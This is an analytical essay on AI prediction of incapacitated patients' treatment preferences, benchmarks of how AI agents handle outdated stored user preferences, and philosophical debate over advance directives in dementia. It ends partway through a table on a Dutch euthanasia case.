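The rows don't show which method is best, because the questions differ in how many people give the same answer and how close the options are. Higher figures in the literature need similar care. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, about a project in Singapore, reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype but doesn't give the number of participants. If participants saw the recommendation before answering, agreement would also be easier to get than a correct prediction. *Words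 to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design in which the agent gives its user a recommendation about CPR with reasons, and the user's inputs go into later prompts.

Supporters often cite a study in which Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a social survey as those people would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, write that accuracy of about 85 percent would be much better than most human surrogates. But as they explain elsewhere in the same article, 85 percent was the models' score as a share of how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the models' ordinary accuracy would be 68 percent, which happens to be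 the average for surrogates. (Survey questions often have more than two options, so 68 percent there may be harder to achieve.)

### Why advice helped surrogates so little

Thiha and colleagues also showed surrogates the model's advice, but the surrogates' accuracy rose only from 55.0 to 61.7 percent. Copying the model would have raised it to 81.7 percent, so they achieved a quarter of the possible gain. If each of the 12 patient-surrogate pairs faced five decisions, which would fit all three percentages, the surrogates went from 33 correct answers out of 60 to 37, and the model got 49. The four extra correct answers could easily be due to chance. The gap between the model and the surrogates is less likely to be, though 12 patients is a very small sample.

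Surrogates must have rejected a lot of good advice. One plausible reason is that they tend to be nearly as certain when wrong as when right, so a surrogate who disagrees with the model will often conclude that the model is wrong. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that no method has reliably improved surrogates' accuracy, and advice from a computer may not improve it either.

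Critics had mostly feared the opposite. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues warned that families facing a painful decision would find it hard to resist a tool that gave a direct, numerical answer. The small trial showed no sign of this, but its choices were presumably hypothetical, and frightened relatives of a patient in intensive care may be more willing to let a machine decide. The result also matters for Rid and Wendler's three roles. If surrogates treat a prediction as one more opinion, most of its extra accuracy is lost. A strong default would preserve more of that accuracy, but it would also overrule relatives who sometimes have information the model lacks.

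### Reading the messages instead

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor (P4) is not useful. If the patient's messages contain clear evidence about the decision, her family and doctors should read them. If they don't, the model relies on patterns it learned from other people. The survey-based design drew the same objection, but the personalised predictor's output may also sound like the patient.

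Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she repeated this view in many messages and posts. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she still told her family she held the old view because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Giving more weight to recent or private messages wouldn't help, because she had recently expressed both views in private. Fine-tuning also discards who she was talking to, which would explain the conflict.

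Marchegiani prefers software that searches Alice's records and shows her family and doctors the relevant statements word for word, for and against, with the date, the setting and a link to the source. Such a search is less private than a prediction because it could expose an affair or a friend's secrets along with Alice's views on paralysis. Marchegiani suggests that someone impartial and bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

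In reply to similar criticisms, Earp and colleagues say that developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's own material, and that only testing will show how well this works. They add that a predictor can offer reasons for people to assess. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which the patient, after hearing that a friend's father had had a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. But Marchegiani points out that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message. The family would have to find the email to check the reason, and they could then read it for themselves.

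Her argument is persuasive about emails and posts, but weaker when the evidence is many small choices. In the cancer study, none of the 28 examples alone answered the next question, but with all of them GPT-4 was right much more often than guessing would be. With a search tool, the family would get all 28 examples and have to work out what they implied. However, both GPT-4 studies and the interview study put the person's answers in the prompt, so they are poor evidence that fine-tuning a model on years of correspondence would work.

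### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. In his view, respecting someone's autonomy means respecting a decision she made, and giving her the treatment she would have preferred isn't enough. Correctly predicting that a friend would sell her house for a certain price doesn't mean she has sold it. Annoni doesn't rule out building these tools, but he thinks supporters should justify them by other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity or relieving her surrogates.

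Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, conceded that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. They described respect for autonomy as a spectrum, with a patient's own directive ranking above any prediction. Funer and Hempeler agree with the ranking for two reasons. The first is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, whereas a prediction is an inference. The second is that making a directive is something the patient did, and here they quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary".

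If the woman with pneumonia meant her form to refuse ventilation even for a treatable pneumonia, a predictor that gave a 95 percent chance of her accepting it today would not cancel that decision. If she never considered that case, the only alternative to the prediction is her daughter's guess, which isn't the patient's act either. Annoni's objection therefore explains why a prediction can't replace a directive, but it gives no reason to prefer a less accurate human guess when the directive doesn't cover the case.

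Ballantyne and Style suggested that a personalised predictor could draft a directive while the person can still correct it. If she read the draft properly and approved it, the prediction would become her decision. Funer and Hempeler likewise want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people plan as into predicting what they would have said.

Supporters also have to decide what a predictor should predict. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the target is the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues chose the second in their 2026 reply. They don't want doctors to withhold an intravenous drug just because the patient had a morbid fear of needles and would have refused it. This is sensible, but the accuracy tests all measure the first target, since they compare predictions with people's answers. They would count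 a prediction that she would refuse the drug as correct, even though it isn't the choice that best fits her values.

### Choices that change the person

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that for some choices the necessary data can't exist. He follows the philosopher L. A. Paul, who holds that people can't know what some experiences are worth to them until they have them. Becoming a parent, her best-known example, may also change what people value, so they can't judge the outcome by their current values. Villiger thinks major medical decisions are often like this.

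Suppose a personalised predictor has to estimate how a man would value life with paralysis. It could use what paralysed people say about their lives, but that would reflect their values rather than his, even if it picked people who closely resemble him. It could instead use patterns in his own past, such as his tendency to enjoy things he has written about warmly, but these reflect his values on other matters. Giving the predictor more of his emails wouldn't solve the problem, because he hasn't lived with paralysis and so has no settled view of it to record.

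Earp and colleagues answer a related complaint, that such systems can't allow for spiritual insight or other transformations, by noting that surrogates also rely on static memories of the patient. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer Villiger's point. A better answer is that the goal of substituted judgment is to determine what the patient would have *chosen*. People choose whether to have children without knowing what parenthood will be worth to them, and others can sometimes predict that choice correctly. Villiger's argument is stronger against a claim that the predictor knows which outcome would be better for the patient.

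### Predictions within best interests

One of the newest proposals, from Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, is to use preference predictors to help decide what is in a patient's best interests. They accept, for the sake of argument, a very strong version of the complaint that predictors rely on impersonal information. But best-interests decisions already rely on such information when nobody knows the patient, and predictors might make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. Weissglass and colleagues say such decisions are common in intensive care and see them as a relatively uncontroversial setting for developing the technology.

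The proposal avoids the complaint about autonomy, because nobody claims to be carrying out the patient's decision. A survey predictor would improve on one doctor's idea of what reasonable people want. But a prediction of what healthy people would choose is only partial evidence of what is good for a patient, particularly because people tend to adapt to conditions they expected to find unbearable. *Artificial Intelligence algorithms cannot recommend a best interests decision* (2023) takes the narrower view that algorithms could help by making the prognosis more accurate. For the pneumonia patient, a better estimate of her chance of going home might be more useful than any estimate of her preferences.

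### From patients to users

The percentages from these tests are a poor guide to how well an agent would book flights, because accuracy depends on how widely people share a preference and how different the options are. Almost anyone whose employer was paying would avoid a night on an airport bench, so an agent could choose the right Lisbon flight while knowing very little about the traveller. It would do worse at choosing between two similar hotels, though a mistake there would usually matter less.

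The findings about learning from a person's choices are more likely to carry over to AI agents. Several examples of those choices can help, further examples may add less, and a language model may miss information that a simpler model uses from the same record. Developers should therefore also compare an agent with a simple model trained on the same user's choices. Repeated use also makes at least one error more likely. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 11 percent chance of getting ten decisions in a row right.

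Villiger's argument applies to few of an agent's tasks. He counts choosing a film as an easy choice, where a good recommendation saves time even if a better film exists. Helping someone decide whether to emigrate would be closer to the medical case. Annoni's objection is stronger for users than for patients, because the Lisbon traveller could say what he wants, whereas the alternative to a prediction about an incapacitated patient is other people's guesses.

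An agent's predictions are also easier to check than predictions about patients. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that even if an incapacitated patient recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants, so asking her may not settle whether a prediction was right. An agent's user can return shoes or complain about a hotel the agent chose, which gives developers evidence from real decisions.

That evidence has a flaw that the medical tests don't share. Villiger, citing Nathaniel Sharadin, notes that a recommendation system can become more accurate by changing people's preferences to fit its predictions. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so someone who keeps watching the recommended kind of film may come to prefer it. An agent that always books the same hotel chain could likewise lead its user to prefer that chain, which would raise the agent's accuracy even if its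 first guess had been wrong.

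## Whether AI agents notice that a stored preference is out of date

The Lisbon traveller's agent has his two-year-old rule about cheap fares and a calendar entry for his back surgery, but he never told it that the surgery affects the rule. To book him a sensible flight, it has to find both records and work out that, because of the surgery, he shouldn't spend a night on an airport bench. Several tests from 2026 measure how often AI systems make such connections.

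### How an agent's memory works

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to store information from earlier conversations and supply it to the model. The simplest method is to paste in the whole history every time, but this gets expensive, and eventually the history no longer fits. Many agents use a separate memory system instead. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems and describes their job as storing new information, recalling it, deleting it, and tidying existing records. One of the systems, Mem0, uses a language model to extract short facts from each conversation and decide whether to add each fact, use it to change or remove an old record, or ignore it. Another, HippoRAG 2, keeps the original passages word for word.

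A stored preference can be wrong from the moment an agent saves it. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), users asked for a two-line summary of a news article, and in 45 percent of episodes the model GLM-5.3 Flash saved a note that the user likes brevity, although the request was only about that article.

To recall something, a typical system turns every memory and the new request into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then scores each memory *m* against the request *q*, often with the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

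similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The model receives the highest-scoring records (ten in Goel's tests). The formula does not include when a record was made or whether it is still true.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks about gear. Months later, the same user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. If the user then asks for a commute plan, the cycling memory scores highly for relevance because it is about commuting. The message about the injury concerns basketball and medicine, so it may score much lower, leading the agent to recommend cycling.

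Favouring recent records helps only a little. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested systems on questions that assumed an outdated fact. The systems answered correctly 28 percent of the time with plain similarity search and 39 percent with an added recency score. Like an expiry date, a recency score also counts against old preferences that still hold.

### The STALE tests

STALE, published in May 2026, has 400 scenarios like the cyclist's. In each one, anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world could infer from a later message that an earlier belief about the user no longer holds, but no message says so. Chao and colleagues excluded giveaway phrases such as "I no longer" and "actually, I now".

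Some conflicts are direct, meaning both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others are knock-on conflicts, in which a change to one fact casts doubt on a different one, as the broken leg does on the cycling. Language models wrote and screened the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

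Each scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in all. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike. The second is a request that takes the old fact for granted, such as one for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as the one for a commute plan.

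The table averages the direct and knock-on conflicts for the nine models that worked from the conversation history itself.

| Model | Asked directly | Old fact assumed | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
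| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

The most alarming results are in the second column. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered correctly when asked whether the old fact still held, but it mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it was true. It also did worse on knock-on conflicts than on direct ones, falling from 92 to 69 percent on direct questions and from 71 to 55 percent on ordinary requests. "Book me a flight to Lisbon" is an example of an ordinary request with a knock-on conflict.

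However, a perfect score may not be the right goal. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. STALE treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. An agent that changed a delivery address on this evidence could send the shopping to the wrong state. The automated grading agreed with human graders 95.8 percent of the time, but they were judging whether answers matched the intended solution, so their agreement doesn't make that solution certain.

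### Finding the new information and failing to use it

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. Only LightMem, at 17.8 percent, scored higher than the model did without a memory system, at 8.7 percent. The other four (Zep, LiCoMemory, A-Mem and Mem0) scored between 5.1 and 8.3 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the plain model, because the full histories were too long for it and the researchers shortened them by removing only irrelevant conversations.

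In LightMem's records, the 20 memories retrieved for the first two kinds of question included the new information in 77.5 percent of cases. But when the question was direct, the old memory came first 88 percent of the time and the new one came first 5 percent of the time. On ordinary requests, LightMem still failed in 79 percent of the cases where it had retrieved the new information.

LightMem could have corrected the record earlier, when the new message arrived. It found the old message among the three most similar memories in 60.5 percent of cases, but classified only 3.3 percent of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store with equal standing. A hospital has much the same problem if it files a patient's new wishes next to her old form without marking which one replaced the other.

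Newer models do better. Goel and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on STALE in November 2026, and it scored 69.8 percent with the history in its prompt. They used their own prompts and grader, so its 15-point lead over Gemini is only approximate. They also switched off Luna's reasoning, so it may be able to score higher.

The comparison between memory systems is more reliable, because the model was the same throughout. With a memory system in place of the full history, Luna scored between 36.4 percent (Letta) and 56.5 percent (HippoRAG 2), at least 13 points lower than with the full history. Answering a question took roughly 3,400 to 6,900 tokens with a memory system, compared with 238,000 with the full history. Pasting in the history also works less well as the history grows. On BEAM, a different test with conversations of 500,000 tokens, that method scored 31 percent and the memory systems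 scored 44 to 59 percent. Somebody who has used an agent for years will probably depend on a memory system, with the loss of accuracy that involves.

### Changes that users state openly

STALE leaves out the case that ought to be easy, in which the user announces the change. Even this can fail when old values pile up. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,200 artificial dialogues in which speakers explicitly reset their preferences. Accuracy on the current value fell from 47.1 percent when there was one earlier value to 31.7 percent when there were six. With one earlier value, 88 of 120 answers were right if the old value was far from the question, but only 25 of 120 if it was close. (The wording differed between the two conditions as well, so distance may not be the whole reason.)

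Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested how assistants handle stated changes over longer periods. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people talking to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. A quarter averages 1,991 conversations, and users add, revise and withdraw information throughout. After one user grows bored of Christopher Nolan's films, the assistant should recommend something else, such as *The Grand Budapest Hotel*.

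Most memory tests reward an answer for containing the right facts and ignore any outdated ones alongside them. Memora subtracts a penalty:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

*P* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of checks that concern outdated facts. If a question has three current facts to include and one outdated fact to leave out, an answer that includes all four scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75. That score is rather lenient for an agent that makes purchases, because a purchase that meets three current preferences and one outdated one may be useless.

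Even so, scores were low. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 53 out of 100 on recommendations over three months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44. Six memory systems running on the older GPT-4o mini scored between 34 and 46. Across all tasks, penalties for outdated information lowered those six systems' scores by about 12 percent after a week and 29 percent after three months. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 failed recommendations and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one, a reader had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography.

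Telling the agent to correct its memory may not help either. In tests by Goel and colleagues, simulated users changed one fact and asked the agent to forget another. The best system carried out 47 percent of the deletions, and none managed more than 3.7 percent of the edits. The edit test was strict, since an agent failed if it gave both the old and new answers to a question that depended on the changed fact. Some of the products also have editing features that the test setup couldn't reach. But the test did measure whether a change carried through to later answers, and a user who says "I don't need the cheapest fare any more" presumably expects the change to carry through to later bookings.

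Agents should sometimes be able to tell from the date alone that a stored preference is out of date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested how agents handle a stored plan when a user returns after a long gap. In one condition, agents presented the expired plan as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days, although they had access to the current date. One likely cause is that stored notes contain words like "tonight" and "tomorrow", which the model reads as if the notes were new.

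### Revising memories as new information arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that tries to update stored memories when the new message arrives. It sorts memories into categories such as health and routine. When a conversation suggests a change, the program searches that category and any others the change might affect. For the broken leg, it would search travel habits as well as health. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the present state as unknown. When the user later asks something, the program treats only memories still marked as active as current facts.

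CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The largest improvement was on questions that assumed an outdated fact, where accuracy rose from zero to between 75 and 78 percent. On ordinary requests, it reached only 32 percent for direct conflicts and 43 percent for knock-on ones, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores without any memory system. CUPMem is much better at rejecting a false assumption the user has voiced than at applying the change unprompted, which the Lisbon booking requires.

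CUPMem's headline score also varies with who runs the test. *TRACE* (2026) reports 81.7 percent from a rerun on 20 scenarios. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, rebuilt CUPMem with a different model and got 51.7 percent. On their own benchmark, it used about 90,600 tokens per case, compared with 3,500 for ordinary similarity search. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes CUPMem as a prototype aimed at STALE rather than a general memory system. It adds that medical test data lack labels marking which conversations contain a conflict, which suggests that CUPMem may have had such labels in its original setting.

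### Tracing which memories depend on which

PACMI, which has the same lead author as that rebuilt version, records the links between memories. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concluded from this that the hotel suits the trip, and decided to book it. If the hotel then sells out, PACMI marks the first note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as historical only. Memories not linked to the first note stay active, even if their wording is similar. For questions about the present, the search raises the scores of active memories and lowers those of superseded ones. A separate check warns the model if the question assumes a superseded fact.

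On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing method made 29. The main reason is probably its check on assumptions rather than its tracing of links. Without the tracing, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Without the check, it got 50 of the 100 questions with outdated assumptions wrong, compared with 3 for the full system. The test was small and simplified. Each case had only six stored memories, the model could see five of them, and the researchers supplied the links by hand.

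A real agent would have to discover the links itself. StateGraph, a later system by the same lead author, tests each possible link by asking a language model whether one memory would still hold if the other were false and everything else stayed the same. It scored 61.7 percent at finding the right links, on a measure that counts both missed and false ones. In 50 cases the researchers wrote themselves, it discarded 5.2 percent of the memories it should have kept and failed to discard 10.8 percent of those it should have dropped. When they had it discard everything connected to a changed fact, wrongful discards rose to 25 percent. For the traveller, that would be like dropping his preference for aisle seats because of the surgery, when a bad back may strengthen that preference. On STALE, StateGraph scored 52.0 percent, practically the same as the rebuilt CUPMem.

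PACMI keeps old records when new ones replace them. Another method, which had a language model overwrite old memories, answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly because the earlier facts were gone. People often misremember their earlier wishes, and an agent that overwrote the fare rule could not show the traveller what he had originally said.

### Comparing recent behaviour with a longer average

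Both of those repairs depend on the user mentioning something that a program can interpret. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, propose a method that watches behaviour. It measures five features of a conversation, such as formality and length, and keeps two averages of each. The short-term one is the mean of the last few values. The long-term one moves a little with every new value pₜ:

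Lₜ = β · Lₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · pₜ

A β close to 1 makes the average change slowly. When the difference between the two averages is large enough relative to their normal variation, the program treats the preference as changed and rewrites its instructions to the model.

In the paper's worked example, a user enjoys two short jokes, then says they have "a serious task now" and asks for detail about quantum computing. The table shows the method applied to that conversation's formality scores, with a two-message window and β = 0.8 chosen for illustration.

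| Message | Formality | Short-term average | Long-term average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Sun and colleagues report that their program detected a change at the third message, and human raters scored its later answers 4.5 out of 5 for fit, compared with 2.2 for answers given without the program. The program also improved several memory systems on a standard test of long conversations. With A-Mem and a 7-billion-parameter model, the score on questions about time rose from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100. This score measures overlap with a reference answer, so it is only indirect evidence that the program tracked anyone's preferences. The models were also small and old.

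The quantum computing user's preferences may not have changed. They had a serious task, and they may want jokes again tomorrow. This hardly matters for tone, because the averages will return to their earlier levels. It matters more if the agent stores "prefers formal answers" as a fact, or if the feature is spending. A person who buys expensive food for a week while a parent is ill would seem to have new tastes. Researchers who study patients also have difficulty telling a bad week from a lasting change.

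Adjusting β doesn't solve this. After a permanent change, *n* observations move the long-term average a fraction 1 − βⁿ of the way to the new value. With β at 0.9, it takes seven bookings to get more than halfway, which is nearly two years for someone who flies four times a year. With β at 0.5, one booking is enough to get halfway, but a single unusual booking also moves the average halfway towards it. Averages also can't help with the first flight after the surgery, because the traveller hasn't yet booked anything that differs from his old habits.

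The cyclist's leg will also heal. A system that marks the cycling memory as stale in March may still recommend the bus in September, when the user is cycling again and sees no reason to say so. StateGraph has a category for temporary exceptions, which leaves the general preference in place, but a program still has to recognise that an exception is temporary and detect when it has ended. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven memory systems and found the lowest accuracy, 47.3 percent, in cases labelled "rollback", which appear to be those where a user's situation returns to what it was before.

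## Whether an earlier wish can overrule a present one

An agent that detects a conflict between a stored preference and what its user wants now still needs a rule for choosing between them. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about the medical version of this problem since the 1980s. They mostly discuss patients with dementia who seem content but had earlier asked doctors not to keep them alive if they developed it.

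The best-known example is Margo, a woman with severe dementia. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) quotes a medical student who remembered her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had signed a form before her illness refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has a pneumonia doctors could easily cure. Margo is enjoying her life, whereas the woman whose form mentions ventilators is too ill to want anything that conflicts with it.

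### Dworkin's case for the earlier wish

Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) had already set out much of the argument. Dworkin held that we should respect even people's bad decisions because autonomy lets them shape a whole life according to their values. He rejected the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them, like smokers who wish they didn't smoke, or a patient who gives up treatment so that somebody else can have it. A directive about dementia helps shape a whole life because it concerns how that life will end.

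He then imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he begs for one.

| The man's condition when he asks | What Dworkin thinks doctors should do |
|---|---|
| Competent, and finds that he wants to live | Give the transfusion |
| Competent, but will almost certainly be appalled tomorrow | Give the transfusion |
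| Deranged by the accident, but will recover and be appalled | Withhold it |

If the man's signed refusal of blood were only *evidence* of what he wants now, doctors could give him blood when he plainly asks for it, even though he is deranged. Dworkin concludes that the document has *authority*. Under this view, which is the core of precedent autonomy, others should follow the document because the man made that decision, until he changes his mind while still competent.

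The argument from this man's case to Margo's is weaker than it looks. The second row shows that future regret isn't enough on its own to justify overruling someone, but regret could still matter in the third row, where the man will have to live with a transfusion he thinks worse than death. It can't matter in Margo's case, because she will never recover and so will never be appalled at her treatment.

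Dworkin's later book adds an argument that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, and they expire, so nobody needs to give dolls to an adult who wanted them as a child. Critical interests are interests in having the things one values come about, and they can outlast the person's awareness of them. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's wish to avoid ending her life in dementia is a critical interest that she still has, although she has forgotten it. On this view, respect for her autonomy and concern for her good both favour letting the pneumonia kill her.

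Dworkin thinks that if a patient with dementia pleads for life-prolonging care she once refused, her autonomy requires doctors to deny it. He admits that this view is harsh, and he allows that doctors may have other good reasons to treat her.

Dworkin limits precedent autonomy to actual decisions in which the patient contemplated her present circumstances. He thinks a family's account of what she would have chosen helps to show what is good for her, but isn't an exercise of her autonomy. The orthodox ranking, by contrast, bases both directives and substituted judgment on autonomy.

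### Dresser and the patient in the bed

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She had argued earlier that a treatment decision can affect only the present and future, so it should serve the patient as they are now.

Dworkin's example of the sailor is a decent answer to the claim that past interests no longer count. But it doesn't show that they outweigh present ones, because looking after the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following Margo's advance directive would deprive her of a life she enjoys.

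Dresser adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) that people overestimate how bad illness will be, so a directive may rest on a mistake. Wijsbek and Nys reply that some people who write directives don't expect to be miserable. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for example, writes that if he ended up happily watching the *Teletubbies*, a television programme for toddlers, this would be the culmination of the horror. He could correctly predict that he would be content and still not want to live that way.

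Whether Dresser's objection succeeds therefore depends on why the person signed. "I don't want to suffer as my mother did" gives no reason to let a contented Margo die, but "I don't want to live without knowing my children, even if I'm happy" does. A directive that only refuses treatment could have been signed for either reason.

Her approach also requires someone to judge how good a patient's life is. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, describes how hard this has been for American courts. For patients whose earlier wishes are unknown, the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Conroy* allowed doctors to stop treatment if the burdens of life clearly outweighed its benefits and the patient was in severe, unavoidable pain. Critics pointed out that this forced treatment on people who were barely conscious and felt little pain. A looser test is based on what a reasonable person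 would want, but it relies on the judgment of healthy people, who tend to undervalue such patients' lives. Dresser thinks a family clearly shouldn't be able to refuse antibiotic pills for someone with mild dementia who enjoys many activities. She finds it much harder to decide about major surgery for someone with moderate dementia, because the patient may not understand why she is in pain.

### Jaworska and what the patient still values

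In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's assumption that patients like these can no longer form critical interests. In Dworkin's account, autonomy combines the ability to value something with the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to act on values long before it destroys the ability to hold them. A woman in the middle stages may still care deeply about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit.

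Suppose this woman once valued independence above everything and asked not to have her life prolonged if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she cares about her family but no longer about independence. Jaworska thinks that her present values should guide her treatment and that her surrogate should help her act on them.

This answers Dworkin well for many people with moderate dementia. It is less clear that it helps Margo, who doesn't recognise her family and may enjoy things without valuing anything. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, offers another argument there for such patients. She argues that a period of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, whereas the present patient would lose everything she has if she died. Den Hartogh would presumably dispute how limited the damage is. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires less than valuing. She thinks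 any patient who can still make choices and exercise her will has a claim to have others respect those choices.

### Whether it is still the same person

A more radical objection is that Margo is not the person who signed the form. On one influential theory, a person continues to exist only as long as enough memories and other psychological connections link her to her earlier self. If severe dementia breaks those links, the person who signed the form no longer exists. Dworkin conceded that many of his conclusions would not hold if this theory were right.

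Wijsbek and Nys answer that we are fundamentally human beings, and persons for only part of our lives. A baby isn't yet a person in the philosophers' sense and somebody with advanced dementia may no longer be one, but each is the same individual throughout life. Otherwise, dementia would end one human being's existence and create another who was already an adult. The objection would also imply that Margo has no claim to her own savings and that her children aren't hers, which hardly anybody accepts.

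The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought that a directive could still apply even if the patient had become a different individual. In their view, if the new individual is not a person, the earlier person keeps something like a property right over her, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. The comparison is hard to accept because the new individual may still be able to enjoy things, unlike a corpse.

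Jeff McMahan's version is more plausible because it allows for degrees. He accepts that Margo is the same individual, but thinks that the weaker the psychological ties between two stages of a life, the less reason a person at one stage has to care about the other. Weak ties therefore reduce an old directive's authority without removing it. McMahan still sides with the earlier self, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Dresser and Jaworska dispute this.

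### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel. Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor meets six conditions. Two of the conditions are that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Since 2002 the law has let a written request replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will.

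Mrs. Cornel wrote her advance directive in 2012, soon after her diagnosis. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and she was determined to avoid the same. The directive asked for euthanasia to take place when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". In 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right". According to Wijsbek and Nys, the Dutch medical association at the time required patients to confirm such requests before a doctor acted, which may explain the new wording. Read literally, though, the new wording required a decision that she would soon be unable to make.

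Mrs. Cornel moved into a nursing home in March 2016. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die, wandered the corridors at night looking for her husband, and cried a lot. But one doctor had found her cheerful, and she never agreed the three times Arends asked whether to help her die. Once she replied that this would be going too far. Arends consulted two independent doctors and the family, then put a sedative in Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her. Mrs. Cornel half rose during the injection, and her family held her down while Arends finished.

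Five bodies ruled on the case, as Buijsen, in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes.

| Body | The written request | Her later words and behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The two versions conflicted, so Arends should have been cautious | Arends should have stopped when she moved | Conditions not met |
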